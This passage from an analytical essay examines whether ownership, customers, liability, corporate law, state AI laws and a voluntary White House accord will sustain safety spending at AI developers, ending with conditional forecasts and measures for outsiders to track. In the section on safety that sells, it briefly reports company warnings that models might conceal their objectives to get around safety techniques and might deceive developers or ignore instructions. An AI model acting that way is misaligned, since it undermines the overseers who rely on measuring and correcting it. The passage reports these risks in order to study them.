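SpaceX is the closest match to Twitter after the sale, because Musk is in charge of both. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 5.3 billion Class B shares out of 13.6 billion. If each Class B share carries ten votes and each other share carries one, as is common at technology companies, Class B has about 87% of the votes. SpaceX is also evaluating a combination with Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs. That would be another capital event and could change SpaceX's debts and Musk's share of the votes.

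Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust, so one person's change of mind matters less. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Such companies don't need a majority of independent directors, though the trust's right to choose most of the board partly makes up for this.

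OpenAI's foundation appoints the directors, but most of them also help to run the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors in that position may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Founder control makes trust and safety spending depend on what the founder wants, and Mark Zuckerberg and Musk wanted different things at different times. The platform record therefore doesn't suggest that founder control is good or bad for safety in general.

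### Whether customers will pay for safety

AI developers have a stronger commercial reason to spend on safety than platforms did. Their business customers want reliable models, and can test a rival's model, write conditions into their contracts and switch developers. Facebook's users paid nothing, and its advertisers cared about moderation mostly when their brands appeared beside offensive content.

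But customers also care about price. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, some companies were already looking for cheaper models in June. In the Associated Press story published by ABC News, Sarah Kreps of Cornell asked whether developers would rethink their guardrails as they compete with openly available Chinese models that refuse fewer requests.

Some customers want fewer limits, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. In September, despite the August ruling in Anthropic's favour, a divided appeals panel upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

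Delaying a release is the hardest safety measure to justify commercially. If Anthropic holds back a model for a month, some customers can switch to a rival's the same day. The loss may be smaller than executives fear, because businesses build software around one model and don't move everything at once. A rival that rushes may also have an embarrassing accident, but the delay costs money immediately whether or not that happens.

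### Whether safety that sells protects safety that doesn't

There is a good case that commercial pressure supports some safety research at AI developers. Customers notice when an AI agent ignores instructions, and the tools for studying that failure can also help researchers study a model that deliberately deceives its developers. The same people often work on both problems.

Anthropic's warnings to investors describe a position in which a developer needs alignment research to trust its own products. In the risk factors that Nolan describes, the company said that its models now do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It also said that its ability to measure alignment might decline because models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives.

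But customers have little way of knowing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would behave differently if it had more freedom.

Platforms and OpenAI have tended to keep the safety work that outsiders could see or demand. Meta still searched for fraud and child exploitation after it ended fact-checking in the US, and OpenAI continued to test its products after it disbanded the Superalignment team.

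Companies can reject even profitable safety measures if the returns are slow. According to Motyl and Ellingson, Meta often resisted protections that reduced engagement in the short term, despite its own experiments on their long-term benefits.

Safety work that helps sell a product probably also protects research that uses the same people and tools. It offers much less protection to tests for rare catastrophes, and almost none to a decision to delay a release.

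### Who pays when a model causes harm

AI developers can't count on the legal protection US platforms have for what their users post, because a chatbot generates its own answers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue a product liability claim against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. SpaceX's $530m litigation reserve also suggests developers can expect to pay for some of the harm they cause to identifiable people.

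Liability works much less well for the largest harms, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose a new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10tn of damage, and the developer could remove the risk with another month's work, at a cost of $2bn. The delay would prevent an expected $10bn of damage, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the company is worth $1tn, its shareholders' expected loss is at most $1bn, half the cost of the delay.

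Insurance could narrow this gap if insurers charged careless developers more. But Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Outsiders would bear most of that loss, as nursing home patients and miners did in the studies of other industries.

### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so only their shareholders can sue over how the directors balance profit against the company's public purpose. A pension fund could easily own enough Anthropic shares to bring such a suit.

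Winning would be much harder, because Delaware's courts usually defer to directors, and no shareholder seems to have won such a case. A court could order directors to change course, but Delaware law makes it difficult to hold them personally liable for damages solely for how they strike the balance. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it can largely choose its own measures.

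The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce their 2025 agreements with OpenAI, but public officials have no such agreement with Anthropic.

SpaceX is an ordinary company registered in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of the stock, for suing directors on the company's behalf. If SpaceX set the minimum at 3%, shareholders would need about 400 million shares to bring such a case. Those with fewer shares could still sue over misleading statements to investors.

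A company can also drop its public benefit status with little publicity. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, founded as a benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped that status by May 2024. Changing Anthropic's structure would need agreement from several groups, according to Stokel-Walker, so its founders would probably find it harder to drop the status.

There is little evidence from listed public benefit corporations. Besides Warby Parker, the Associated Press names the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems. Veeva listed as a conventional company in 2013 and converted in 2021, which shows that investors in a listed company will sometimes accept the duty. In 2020, Delaware had made it easier to convert in either direction by lowering the required shareholder vote from two-thirds to a simple majority. Etsy's managers decided in 2017 not to convert, soon after activist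 investors demanded lower costs.

None of these public benefit corporations has publicly faced a choice between a large amount of revenue and preventing a disaster. Their record shows that a company with this legal form can survive on the stock market, but not that the form protects expensive safety work.

### What the law requires whatever the owner wants

Three US states have passed laws that apply to the largest AI developers, whoever owns them. The dates and main duties below come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

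| Law | Main duties | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

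A safety framework explains how a developer assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California could therefore fine Anthropic for breaking a promise to pause, but not for withdrawing one, as the company did in February.

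None of the three laws appears to set a minimum for safety staff, computing power or testing time. SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that reaches the same abilities through better methods could fall below that threshold.

The whistleblower rule covers staff who work on serious risks and report them to officials or to people inside the company with the authority to act, but it doesn't clearly cover a researcher who talks to an outside tester. This is part of the dispute between OpenAI and the three people it dismissed.

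State fines are small relative to AI developers' revenue. SB 53 allows up to $1m per violation, and New York allows up to $1m for a first violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The EU can fine platforms up to 6% of global revenue under the DSA, which would be about $4bn for a company of Anthropic's size. X cut its moderators despite that threat, so the state fines alone are unlikely to change a major decision. Publicity and the risk of shareholder lawsuits may matter more.

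The White House accord of September 2026 goes further than California and New York on outside checks, but it is voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, it originally had no dates, and the companies agreed to these in December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
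- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a narrower task than making a model safe. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies could meet every deadline by hiring people, without anyone outside learning what they found.

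Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so she gains if the government demands accredited firms like hers, but her concern is valid because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the administration has said it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, so signatories to the accord have little reason to expect a penalty if they fall short.

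### Staff who can resign

Most content moderators work for contractors and are easy to replace. AI researchers are scarce, and rivals compete to hire them, so their employers have more reason to listen to them. For example, OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated within five days of his firing.

But they did so to bring back a chief executive, and safety researchers have had less success on their own. Jan Leike's resignation did not save the Superalignment team. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September over safety concerns, but the company carried on with its plans. On the day of the listing, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters, according to Nolan.

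Former Anthropic employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Both accounts may be true of different parts of a company that size.

A listing makes it easier for staff to leave, because they can eventually sell their shares. That strengthens a threat to resign, but the most worried people may go first and leave their colleagues with less influence. Automation could weaken the influence of all staff, because a developer has less to fear from a walkout if models do most of the safety research. Similarly, Meta depends less on reviewers now that software does more of their work.

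### Conditional forecasts

These forecasts cover SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI until the end of 2028. Each percentage is a judgement, based on a handful of cases, of how likely the outcome is if the condition is met.

| If | Then | Platform case | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law demands the figures | None of the three regularly publishes both its safety headcount and its safety computing | Meta's broad totals, Roblox's combined cost line | High, 85% |
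| A prosecutor or major customer threatens a developer over a specific harm | The developer tightens its protection against that harm within three months | Facebook in 2013, Pornhub in 2020 | High, 85% |
| Anthropic's revenue keeps growing quickly | Its safety staff grows, but by a smaller percentage than revenue | Facebook from 2018 to 2021 | Moderate, 70% |
| SpaceX's interest bill exceeds a fifth of its revenue | It makes large layoffs that include safety staff | Twitter in 2022 | Moderate, 60% |
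| Anthropic's revenue stops growing and its shares stay below half the offer price for six months | It shrinks or merges a team working on long-term risks | Meta and Match Group in 2022 | Moderate, 55% |
| A new person or group takes control of one of the three | Its safety staff changes by more than a third within a year | Twitter after its sale | Low, 40% |

The last forecast gets a low figure because Twitter is the only well-documented example. YouTube expanded its moderation gradually after Google bought it, and nobody knows what happened to the number of moderators at Pornhub or TikTok's US venture.

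Anthropic's founders could prove the fifth forecast wrong, since investors can't remove them. But investors couldn't remove Zuckerberg either, and he still made deep cuts when Meta's revenue and share price fell together.

### What outsiders could track

Anthropic listed only in November, so there is still time to record a baseline before its first annual report. Five measures would be useful:

- **Safety staff.** Count people in named teams, and separate alignment research, dangerous-capability testing and misuse prevention. Meta's 40,000 shows how little a single total explains.
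- **Share of computing power.** Ask for both the share and the amount. If a developer doubles its computing and safety's share falls from 10% to 6%, safety researchers still have 20% more than before.
- **Testing time.** Measure the days between giving testers a nearly final model and releasing it, and record how many testers had access. Developers rarely publish the first date, but outside testers could.
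- **Published research.** Follow safety papers by team over at least a year. A fall may mean less research or more secrecy, and both would matter to outsiders.
- **Departures.** Compare the rate at which safety staff leave with the rate for other researchers, and note whether the company fills their jobs. A few famous resignations can give a misleading impression in either direction.

The auditors hired under the accord could collect the first three figures without revealing trade secrets, if their contracts allow it. By February 2027 outsiders should be able to ask each signatory who its auditor is, whether the auditor can see staffing and computing records, and whether anyone will publish the results.
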